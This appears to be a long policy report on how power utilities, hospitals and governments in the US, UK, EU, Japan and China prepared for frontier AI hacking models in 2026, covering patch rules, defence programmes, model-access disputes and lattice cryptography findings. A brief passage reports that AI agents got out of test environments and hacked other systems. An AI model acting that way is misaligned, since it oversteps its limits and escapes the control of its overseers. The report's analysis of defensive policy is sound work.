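Suppose Microsoft releases a Windows patch in early December, and a computer that controls a generator needs it. The company that supplied the control software first tests the patch with its own product, because a change in Windows could stop the software from reading a sensor. If the power company installs the patch without the supplier's approval, it may lose the supplier's support. The supplier approves the patch in January, but the generator is running through the winter peak, so the plant waits for its planned shutdown in April. The installation takes an hour and happens four months after the patch was released. Both waits are typical of power plants, though the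 dates here are invented. Control centres can often move faster, because they have a backup system that can take over during the update.

Patches also don't stop every attack. Many control devices carry out any command they receive without checking who sent it. In December 2015, attackers used stolen login details to get into the control systems of three Ukrainian power distributors and open their circuit breakers. About 225,000 customers lost power until staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which took several hours.

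The Internet Security Alliance (2026) cited that attack when discussing the energy sector and complained that the usual response in operational technology is still to "shut the site down, then remediate". It wants utilities to be able to isolate one infected part of a control network while the rest keeps running. Otherwise, a utility that shuts down a site to protect it may cause the outage the attacker wanted.

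### The 35-day rule

NERC, the grid's reliability authority, requires companies that run the high-voltage grid to follow its security patching standard, *CIP-007-6*. At least once every 35 days, a company must check which newly released security patches apply to its systems. Within 35 days of finishing that check, it must install the applicable patches or have a dated plan for reducing the risk in another way.

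If a patch comes out just after an assessment, it can wait 35 days for the next one and another 35 days for installation:

$$35 + 35 = 70 \text{ days}$$

Anthropic's limit allows about 45 days between a patch and the publication of full details for flaws found by Mythos Preview. A power company could therefore meet both of NERC's limits and still not install the patch until about 25 days after the details are published.

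A company that writes a plan instead can take much longer. It sets its own completion date, and a senior manager or that manager's delegate can approve an extension. The standard sets no maximum time. This flexibility makes sense for a turbine that can't stop, but it also lets a company comply with the rule while the flaw remains.

The rule also covers only flaws that already have a patch, according to *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards. A warning that a new model can find thousands of flaws doesn't start either 35-day period.

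Companies are exempt from the patch rule if none of their systems has a high or medium rating for its possible effect on the grid. Most local distribution equipment, which carries power to homes and hospitals, is also exempt. NERC covers this equipment mainly where it protects the wider grid, such as a system that can automatically cut off 300 megawatts of demand to prevent a collapse. This fits NERC's job of keeping the main grid stable, but an attack on an exempt utility could still leave a town without power. Other NERC standards place lighter duties on low-rated systems. The patch rule's successor, *CIP-007-7*, keeps the same exemptions. Rosemond's *Security Patch Management* still explained the older version to Texas companies in 2026.

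Some of the standard's other requirements help even against an unknown flaw. Companies must close network ports they don't need, guard against malicious code and record logins. Where technically feasible, they must keep most of these records for at least 90 days. Ninety days would have been too short for the SolarWinds attack, which was discovered more than eight months after the first tampered update went out.

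### Why hospitals wait for others

A hospital can patch its own office computers, but it depends on the manufacturer to patch the software in a scanner or an infusion pump. If hospital staff changed that software themselves, they might alter how the device treats patients.

Since March 2023, US law has required a manufacturer that wants to sell a new internet-capable device to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing flaws and a list of the device's software components. The FDA usually doesn't need to review a patch that only improves security, so most of the delay comes from the manufacturer's tests and the hospital's schedule. The law does little for older devices, because it applies when a manufacturer seeks a new authorisation, and hospitals may use a scanner for ten years or more.

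Hospitals also can't stop treating patients while they make repairs. A bank can close its website for a night, but an emergency department needs test results and medication records at all hours. A city hospital can sometimes send ambulances elsewhere, but a rural hospital may be the only one within an hour's drive.

Small hospitals often have no security specialist. *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals* (Geller, 2026) lists small and rural healthcare organisations among the country's most vulnerable infrastructure operators. *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis* (Geller, 2026) attributes the sector's risks to regulatory failures, tight funding and consolidation. Consolidation adds risk because it leaves many hospitals dependent on the same few companies.

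The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare showed how serious that dependence could be. The company, part of UnitedHealth Group, passed claims and payments between insurers, hospitals and pharmacies, and handled about 15 billion transactions a year. UnitedHealth's chief executive later told Congress that on 12 February criminals used stolen login details to enter through a remote-access service that didn't require a second proof of identity. Nine days later they locked the company's systems with ransomware, and UnitedHealth disconnected the systems to contain the damage.

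Pharmacies then couldn't check patients' insurance, and hospitals couldn't send bills. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, and 94 percent reported financial harm and 74 percent a direct effect on patient care. The association's members were seeking government help at the time, but the scale of the disruption isn't in doubt. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom and lent providers billions of dollars. The criminals had also stolen data on about 190 million people.

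No hospital could have prevented this by patching its own systems. A warning would have helped hospitals only if they had used the time to borrow enough cash to pay staff or to arrange a second way to send claims. The supplier could have done much more with the same warning by requiring a second proof of identity at one login page.

### What reached the utilities

Federal officials contacted the power industry when AI companies seemed close to releasing models with advanced hacking skills. Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, told S&P Global (2026) that officials had encouraged utility executives and AI developers to discuss what the models meant for the sector. This was gentler than the Treasury's summons to bank chiefs. Coe said the industry and the government would have to produce and apply fixes as quickly as the models found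 flaws, which few power companies can do.

The electricity industry already had a good channel for more specific warnings in its information-sharing centre, the E-ISAC. The centre serves more than 1,900 organisations, and its members account for over 85 percent of the electricity meters in North America, according to testimony to Congress (Ball, 2025). It can hold a broadcast call within hours of a major incident. NERC can also issue alerts that require companies to report their progress on protective measures, as it did after SolarWinds. The E-ISAC shares much of its analysis through a secure portal, so outsiders can't easily find out what it told utilities about Mythos.

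Executive Order 14409 had promised local utilities and rural hospitals help with AI security tools. Coe's association uses Department of Energy money to run an assessment programme for its members. Assessors examine a utility's office systems, operational technology and security policies, and can award a gold, platinum or diamond designation. The association extended the application deadline from 30 June to the end of July so that more utilities could take part. The assessments can show a small utility where to start, but its own staff still have to make the repairs.

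Anthropic offered more direct help in June, with up to $15 million in credits for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Smaller governments could apply for up to $100,000 each, and local districts that run power or water systems could get some of the remaining places in the program, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. At $100,000 each, the credits would cover 150 governments, while the United States has about 2,000 community-owned power utilities alone. The credits pay only for using the model, so a utility still needs someone who can check the model's findings.

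Constantin reported that by October, Anthropic had given models and technical support to more than half of US states. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, wrote only that the company had offered them. Neither said how much of this help reached local utilities.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees NERC, continued its regular audits of power companies. *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a summary by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, reports that staff found new power plants running before their owners had registered them. NERC enforces its standards on registered companies, so late registration also delays security checks. The auditors also found that affiliates and suppliers sometimes controlled groups of generators, and they raised concerns about the access companies gave to AI tools. A utility that uses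 AI to protect its control systems has to make sure attackers can't get in through the tool.

### What reached the hospitals

The health department's preparedness agency, ASPR, coordinates the federal government's work with the health sector. ASPR's *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), published in October, pointed hospitals to two guides from the sector's coordinating council, one on the risks of buying AI from suppliers and the other on managing AI inside a health organisation. Both mainly concern the AI that hospitals use themselves, so they offer less help against an attacker with a better model.

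ASPR's older advice is more useful for that purpose. Its voluntary performance goals start with a second proof of identity at login, a list of equipment, prompt patching and a plan for responding to attacks. ASPR also publishes guidance on keeping a hospital running when its computers fail, but it can't require hospitals to follow any of this advice.

Other groups started later. In August, the health AI coalition CHAI formed a work group to write playbooks on defending against frontier models and using them for defence (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*). This was four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

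Practical federal help for rural hospitals began on 26 October, when National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross launched Project Lifeline 250 in South Carolina. The six-month pilot gives rural hospitals free services from companies including Microsoft, Cisco and Zscaler. Cairncross said the pilot would defend hospital networks, replace high-risk and outdated devices, and supply backup devices after an attack so hospitals could continue critical care. The backup devices are a good use of the money because they help no matter which flaw an attacker uses.

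The pilot started 146 days after the president signed the order and 202 days after the Mythos announcement. *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina* (Starks, 2026) reported that Cairncross's office hadn't said what would happen after the pilot's six months ended. The only such partnerships it had publicly discussed were with Republican-led states, including a similar pilot for water utilities in Texas. *White House backs cyber pilot to shield rural hospitals* (Salivio, 2026) reported in November that the health department was also taking part.

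The pilot will also test tools for nationwide use, according to *South Carolina's rural hospitals receive free cyber support under pilot program* (Muoio, 2026). It may later help hospitals elsewhere, but by early December 2026 the order's promise had brought this programme to rural hospitals in only one state. The need was already clear from 2025, when healthcare organisations reported 804 large data breaches affecting more than 140 million people.

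### Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program

On 8 October, Anthropic launched a programme that provides its models, threat research and on-site engineers to companies that protect operational technology. These companies use them to find and repair flaws in their customers' systems (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*). A utility with no AI specialists could therefore benefit through a company it already employs.

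| Type of company | Founding partners |
|---|---|
| Consultancies | Accenture, Booz Allen Hamilton, Deloitte, PwC |
| Security companies | CrowdStrike, Dragos, Insane Cyber, Nozomi Networks, Palo Alto Networks |
| Equipment makers | Hitachi, Rockwell Automation |

The equipment makers could make the biggest difference. A consultancy that finds a flaw in a controller still has to ask the manufacturer for a patch, while Rockwell can write and approve patches for its own controllers. Hitachi said it would join the programme's working groups and contribute its knowledge of operational technology. Neither company can decide when a power plant shuts down to install a patch.

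Anthropic wrote that "critical infrastructure is hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix" and planned to begin with a small group of providers to learn what worked. The programme focuses first on power grids, water systems, transport networks and government systems. Anthropic didn't list hospitals, though it said it would expand its wider security effort to new areas.

At the launch, Anthropic didn't say who would pay for the computing or whether partners would get free access to its models. Sabin also noted that it was unclear how partners would test and install repairs without disrupting utilities. Partners could try a patch on spare equipment first, but many small utilities don't have a complete spare system, and building one takes time and money.

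### Planning for failures that spread

A power failure quickly affects every other sector. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* describes a hypothetical 2030 attack that cuts power, grounds flights and stops bank withdrawals, while hospitals run low on backup power. The article gives no estimate of how likely such an attack is. According to the article, the mainland United States has more than 7,000 power plants on three separate grids. Taking down all three grids would be far harder than attacking one utility, but a regional failure would still affect the area's hospitals, telephone networks and banks.

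In the article, Andrew Faulhaber argues that CISA has to coordinate the national response without clear power to direct other departments. He wants the Cyber Unified Coordination Group, the temporary body the government used after SolarWinds, to have a permanent site where officials can work together in person. A permanent site is a sensible precaution, since an attack could disrupt the networks officials would otherwise use to communicate, and officials said after SolarWinds that their only shared channel had been email.

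Large companies had begun their own planning before Mythos. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure grew out of a working group for finance, energy and telecommunications, and launched in February 2026 as a non-profit that could admit more members. The alliance's *Communications, Energy, and Financial Services Unite to Secure Critical Infrastructure* describes it as a central point for planning across sectors and managing crises. Its nine founders include JPMorgan Chase, AT&T and four energy companies, but no hospital group.

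The alliance is preparing for what it calls a "polycrisis", a national emergency that threatens many kinds of infrastructure at once, both physically and digitally. Its executive director, Michele Guido of Southern Company, gave the example of a natural disaster that strikes a region during a major cyberattack. The companies' exercises showed that plans for a severe hurricane didn't work well in such a case. After a hurricane, a power company can borrow repair crews from places the storm missed, but those crews may have to stay where they are if a cyberattack threatens their own region.

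The alliance wants an agreed procedure for who makes which decisions. Power companies need telephone networks to direct their repair crews, and telephone networks need electricity. If both have failed, somebody has to choose which exchange gets power first, when a hospital on its last day of generator fuel may also need it. The alliance also plans to map these dependencies and help CISA extend its response playbooks across sectors. Utility Dive reported in May that the alliance had given itself about 18 months for this work.

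The alliance's leaders want to include small utilities' experience but will admit only companies with the resources to contribute. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's information-sharing centre, warned that the alliance could confuse operators if it duplicated or bypassed centres like his. Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, said that private groups could move faster than the government but would lack its intelligence and protection from antitrust law. In July the Department of Homeland Security proposed a replacement for the disbanded council, which had let government and industry meet without antitrust concerns, according to Geller's *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (2026).

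### Thirty days without a patch

Suppose a regional utility and a rural hospital hear that attackers will have a much more capable model in 30 days. Nobody has identified a specific flaw, so there is no patch to install. The utility has ten people who can spend half their time preparing, which gives it about 800 hours over four weeks. The hospital has two IT staff who can spare one day a week each, or 64 hours. The table gives invented estimates of the work.

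| Measure | Utility, hours | Hospital, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Require a second proof of identity for remote logins | 80 | 20 |
| Find every machine that the internet can reach | 60 | 16 |
| Restore an important system from its backup | 160 | 12 |
| Practise working without computers | 200 | 16 |
| Separate critical equipment from office computers | 240 | 80 |
| Total | 740 | 144 |
| Time available | 800 | 64 |

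The utility can finish all five measures. If NERC's standard covers its main systems, the utility should already know which network ports they need. It can close suppliers' remote connections except during maintenance, and send crews to practise operating substations by hand. If attackers reach the office network, the utility may then be able to disconnect it and keep the power on.

The hospital has just enough time for the first four. Nurses can practise recording medication on paper, and the laboratory can practise telephoning urgent results. But its staff can't also separate scanners and pumps from the office network, and a mistake in separating them could cut doctors off from test results. The hospital should also ask its main suppliers how it would send claims or reach patient records if they failed.

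These measures can greatly reduce the expected harm even though the flaw remains. If the chance of a successful attack is $h$ a day, the patch is $d$ days away and an attack would cost $A$ days of normal service, the expected loss is roughly

$$h \times d \times A$$

With a 0.05 percent daily chance of an attack, a 180-day wait and 20 days of disruption, the hospital would expect to lose 1.8 days of service. If the login measure halves the chance of an attack, and good backups and practice cut the disruption to 8 days, the expected loss falls by 80 percent, to 0.36 days. The login measure would help less against a flaw that lets attackers skip the login, but the backups and paper procedures would still work.

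An outside engineer could do the hospital's remaining 80 hours of work in two weeks. To finish within the 30 days, the engineer would have to start by about day 16, so a programme would need staff and agreements with hospitals in place before the warning.

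## April to December 2026: governments that do not host the leading developers

Hospitals in Leeds, Lyon and Ohio may run the same operating system, network equipment and billing software, so a flaw in any of these products can expose all three hospitals. The companies whose models were best at finding such flaws in 2026 were American. A government elsewhere cannot make them delay a release to protect its hospitals, and it may not learn what a model can do until the public does.

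The American review widened the gap. Executive Order 14409 allows US agencies up to 30 days to study a new model. Selected partners may then preview it, as they did for 13 days with GPT-5.6. If the agencies used all 30 days and the preview again lasted 13, a foreign agency that got the model along with those partners would have 13 days to test it and warn operators before release, while US agencies would have had 43.

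### Britain's tests depend on goodwill

Britain had better access than most, and in April its AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a 32-step simulated attack that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. The simulated network had no defenders, and the exercise didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, so the results can't show how it would do against a well-defended target. AISI also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving at the cap, so the scores may understate its ability.

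AISI then built harder exercises in consultation with the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, called Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the summer, had failed every time.

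The institute ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so an ordinary user should find such an attack harder, though how much harder is uncertain. AISI has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

AISI has no legal power to demand a model. It relies on developers' goodwill, and changing this would take legislation (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). A 2024 agreement with its American counterpart promised joint testing and shared model access (AI Safety Institute, *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*). Despite this, Politico reported in September 2026 that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own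 reviews.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That is the time between Politico's story on 24 September and the Telegraph's report of the reversal on 11 October, so the actual interruption may have been longer. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

Even 17 days is longer than the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6. If a developer had given a new model a preview of that length during the interruption, AISI could have missed all of it.

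### From the institute to a water company

AISI measures what models can do, and the NCSC advises organisations on how to respond. In an April post, AISI itself recommended regular security updates, strict control of who can log in, careful configuration and thorough record-keeping. It referred readers to Cyber Essentials, an NCSC scheme that covers such basics. This was sound advice for a water company, but it did not identify any product to check first.

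In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

By December, a public warning could follow a test result within a day. The NCSC published its response to the Zero Energy result on the day the result came out. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and patching within hours. A power company that has to wait for a planned shutdown can't patch that quickly, though it can usually start reducing its exposure. GPT-6.2 Astra was already on public release with its safeguards on, so the published warning gave operators no time to prepare before the model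 came out, though the NCSC may have warned some of them privately.

The government made more measurable progress on its own systems. On 12 October, six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Cabinet Office reported in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that two pilots with frontier models had helped find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities. Ministers decided to extend the work. For hospitals and utilities, the government promised in the same announcement to explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Officials still had to settle the details with Parliament and the operators.

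### The European Union's wait for Mythos

EU institutions took much longer to get the model. OpenAI made the first offer, in a letter to the European Commission offering access to its new model, IAPP reported. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for the company, wrote the letter and said the aim was to help defend Europe's institutions and utilities. A week earlier Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and officials from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

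At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree terms. Heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported, citing the Financial Times, that one open question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. This is a reasonable concern, because an agency that searches its network with a model running on a foreign company's servers may reveal the network's weaknesses to that company.

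Then the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5. On 1 July, the day after the department lifted its controls, the Commission confirmed that the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA began testing Mythos 5 around September, about three months after the offer and five months after the April announcement. It still did not have access to the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

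Five months is a large part of the time before anyone can download a comparable model. The AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. At a gap of four to seven months, a downloadable match for Mythos Preview would appear between August and November. It may have taken longer, because Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend when it was released, but ENISA was starting its tests well inside that period.

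### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

Unlike AISI, the Commission has legal power over developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, against companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU. It can demand a developer's documentation and further information. If that doesn't settle whether the company is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require the developer to provide access for the evaluation through its programming interface, or even to source code.

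After an evaluation, the Commission can require extra safeguards, or order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported in August. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, via Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

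These powers are rather poorly suited to a capability jump. They apply to models that a company has placed on the EU market, and it is debatable whether a limited preview for chosen partners counts. They are meant for checking the developer, so they do not give ENISA or a hospital the right to use the model to search for flaws. Withdrawing a model could also cut off European defenders, as the June restrictions cut off Anthropic's partners.

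The EU's code of practice for these models comes closer to an early warning. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the code with Chinese rules and describes two useful provisions. A developer has to define levels of dangerous capability, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when its models might pass the highest. It also has to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

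The estimate matters more here because it could reach officials before the model exists. But it is only the developer's forecast, and Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that such forecasts will sometimes be wrong, since that model's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding. Someone also has to pass the information on to a grid operator.

### Reporting flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act

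Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, puts duties on companies that make software and connected equipment. From 11 September 2026, they must report any product flaw that attackers are already exploiting. American manufacturers that sell in the EU have the same duties as European ones.

In an invented example, a German maker of building-control software learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 5 October that attackers are using an unknown flaw in its product. It releases a patch on 15 October.

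| Time limit | In the example | What the manufacturer reports |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the attacks | Tuesday 6 October, 9 a.m. | That attackers are using a flaw, and in which EU countries it knows the product is available |
| 72 hours after learning of them | Thursday 8 October, 9 a.m. | The product, the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and what the maker and users can do |
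| 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | 29 October | A full description, the severity, the security update and anything known about the attackers |

Each report goes through a single platform to ENISA and to a national response team, in this case Germany's. That team then alerts its counterparts in the other countries where the product is sold. It can delay the alert on security grounds, for example when a patch is nearly ready and a leak would do more harm than waiting. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and any steps they can take. The same 24-hour and 72-hour limits apply to severe security incidents at the manufacturer, with a final report due a month after the second notice.

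This gives European governments a channel that doesn't depend on an AI company's goodwill or on the US government. But manufacturers have to report a flaw only after attackers have begun using it. If a model finds a thousand flaws and attackers use ten of them, manufacturers have to report those ten, and the other 990 go through ordinary coordinated disclosure. The Act also excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules, so a hospital would hear about flaws in its office software this way but not about flaws in its scanners.

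While the law was being drafted, security researchers objected that it would give many government offices details of unpatched flaws. The staged reports and the power to delay reduce that risk but do not eliminate it. The platform is also an attractive target for spies, as is America's Gold Eagle clearinghouse.

### Japan and China

Japan's most useful law in this area predates Mythos. In May 2025 its parliament passed legislation on what it calls active cyber defence. Infrastructure operators in designated sectors must tell the government when they introduce certain important computer systems, and must report intrusions. The police and the armed forces can disable servers used in serious attacks, normally with prior approval from an independent commission. The government planned to have the whole system working in 2027.

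The register could be more useful than the power to counterattack. If Japan's cyber office hears that a model has found flaws in a particular controller, it can look up who runs that controller and call them. Few governments can do this. When the law passed, the 15 designated sectors included electricity, water and finance but not hospitals.

China has capable developers of its own, but their best models trail the American ones by some months, and Project Glasswing's partners did not include its utilities. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases. According to Zhang and colleagues, guidelines issued that September tell companies offering generative AI how to respond. They sort incidents into ten categories, including cyberattacks generated by AI, with four levels of severity, and divide the work into four phases:

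1. prevention and preparation
2. monitoring and early warning
3. response and rescue
4. recovery and reconstruction

The guidelines are written for the company running the AI service. They recommend, for instance, that it monitor what users ask and what the model answers in real time. That would help if criminals misused a Chinese chatbot, but it does little for a Chinese power company attacked with an American model. (China's rule that companies report flaws to a ministry within two days covers only what those companies find.)

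Zhang and colleagues also think Chinese rules focus more on harmful content and ordinary security than on catastrophe. They want regulators to require each leading developer to state in advance which test results would make it add safeguards. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory already has "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can halt a release, including thresholds for hacking ability.

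DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability but hasn't published the results. Since anyone can download its open-weight models, American officials may have to find out after release what a new one can do, much as European officials had to with Mythos.

### Should allies get the model?

The case for sharing is that countries use much of the same software. If ENISA finds a flaw in industrial controllers from Siemens, a German company, the patch can also protect American factories that use them. Glasswing's first named partners were all American, so foreign agencies would probably examine products those partners had less reason to search.

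The argument against including allied agencies is that each new recipient can leak. Suppose each has a 0.01 percent chance of leaking on any given day, and the secret has to last 90 days. Under the same rough model as for the Heartbleed embargo, ignoring independent discovery, the chance that nobody leaks is 96 percent with five recipients and 87 percent after adding ten foreign agencies. With 200 recipients, roughly the size of Glasswing by June, the chance is 17 percent, and adding the same ten agencies lowers it only to 15 percent. The leak rate and duration are invented, and a government agency attracts more spies than the average company. Still, secrecy is a much better reason to keep allies out of a very small group than out of a group of 200.

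The risk also depends on what a government shares. Access to a model is safer to share than details of an unrepaired flaw, because a developer can cut off a stolen account on its own servers but nobody can take back the details. Test results are safer still, a point made in the 2024 proposals for capability reporting, so Washington could send allies the results on the first day of a review, even if it wanted to wait before letting them use the model.

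Disagreement over foreign access may have contributed to the June shutdown. The Council on Foreign Relations notes a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Both sides' public accounts concern the jailbreak instead, so the disagreement's role in the shutdown remains unconfirmed.

Writers in the United States and Europe have warned about the harm such interruptions cause. An article in War on the Rocks argued that every unpredictable pause in American access pushes foreign governments and companies towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. Open-weight models also appeal to defenders because no government can switch them off. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. If they are right, withholding a model from allies gives those allies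 less time to prepare and delays attackers only briefly.

### What the American framework allows

Outsiders don't know whether the unpublished US framework limits sharing with foreign governments. Conner still listed this as an open question on 13 October. The September request to keep models from AISI seemed to reflect a rule that American agencies get models first, but it may have been a separate decision.

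The reversal is clearer for Britain, where American developers can now give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the US administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on the Telegraph's. The White House and the companies didn't immediately comment. The next day, the Cabinet Office announced that AISI was testing the latest models after working with developers and the US government, which supports the account. The report concerned only Britain, so it doesn't settle what a developer may give ENISA or Japan.

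Britain and Canada agreed on 13 October to share information on frontier AI risks and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). If AISI gets a model early and its Canadian counterpart doesn't, Canadian utilities could still benefit from AISI's evaluation results, provided the developer's terms let AISI share them.

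## October to December 2026: rising attacks and warnings about encryption

While ENISA was starting its tests of Mythos 5, attackers were using cheaper models. On 24 November Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said they were using existing methods, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

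Organisations that had kept up with their repairs were therefore fairly safe from this wave, but many had not. According to NCSC's *Cyber chief*, "tech on the cheap" had left Britain with old weaknesses that AI could now find, and AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure were likely within two years.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, Nippon.com reported. That is nearly eight times the daily rate in spring. AI probably played a part in many of these breaches, but a count of reports can't show how many, and one break-in at a shared supplier can produce a lot of reports.

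On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek. Operators who first heard of the campaigns from this warning learned of them at least five weeks after they began.

Serious new flaws also kept appearing. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) listed several from the previous few weeks, including PHP2Shell, named after PHP, the programming language behind many websites. Operators can patch flaws like these. In the same weeks, AI companies also found weaknesses in cryptography, which is much harder to replace.

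### The lattice papers

Most encrypted connections begin with public-key cryptography. Two computers that have never been in contact use it to agree on a secret key, and a website uses it to prove its identity with a digital signature. The most common methods today are RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. A large quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to solve certain problems quickly, could break both. Nobody has built one large enough, but NIST has already approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. The main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures.

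On 16 November Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers results about lattices, the mathematics behind both replacements. It also told the US government before publishing. On 17 November a workshop at MIT held a session called "Understanding the Anthropic results". The organisers changed the title to "Discussion" on 29 November. That day people who had attended announced the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 experts according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), and said a statement was coming.

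By then, rumours had spread to cryptography that the papers didn't cover. On 30 November, Nanos and colleagues reported rumours of a break in 2,048-bit RSA, which many websites use. They also noted that the security engineer Steve Weis had used Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. That doesn't make 2,048-bit keys breakable, because factoring takes far more work as the number gets longer.

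Anthropic published the papers the same day, along with a link to the panel's assessment.

### What the lattice result threatens

A lattice is a regular grid of points, in this case with hundreds of dimensions. Finding a secret hidden in it is easy with the right key and extremely hard without one. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, which have an algebraic pattern that makes the calculations more efficient. Anthropic's algorithm requires a quantum computer and exploits this pattern, which the best practical attacks don't use.

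CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as roughly

$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

where $n$ is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks stays fixed. Cryptographers had expected the time to grow much faster with $n$. But slower growth helps an attacker only once the blocks are large enough, as two invented formulas show. Suppose an old attack takes $2^{n/4}$ steps and a new one takes $n^{5\log_2 n}$.

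| Block size $n$ | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | $2^{64}$ steps | $2^{320}$ steps |
| 1,024 | $2^{256}$ steps | $2^{500}$ steps |
| 4,096 | $2^{1024}$ steps | $2^{720}$ steps |

The new attack is faster only in the last row. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use blocks of size 256, and their stronger versions add blocks instead of enlarging them. For the smallest versions of both, CIRG estimated that the real attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. The best earlier attacks need far less computation, and even those are far from practical.

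So the papers don't endanger anyone using the new standards today, but they weaken the argument that structured lattices will stay secure for decades. The panel expected the attack to improve soon, and nobody knows whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to attack blocks of size 256. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, which are less efficient, and some of its results strengthened the case for them.

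The panel recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, since a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far less effort. It advised adopters to choose the highest security level they could support, and to combine methods based on different mathematics so that one failure wouldn't expose everything. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) told organisations already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a rushed key change was more likely to expose their data than the new attack.

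### The findings that officials did not describe

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in use but did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged the owners of classified and military systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's guidance that night.

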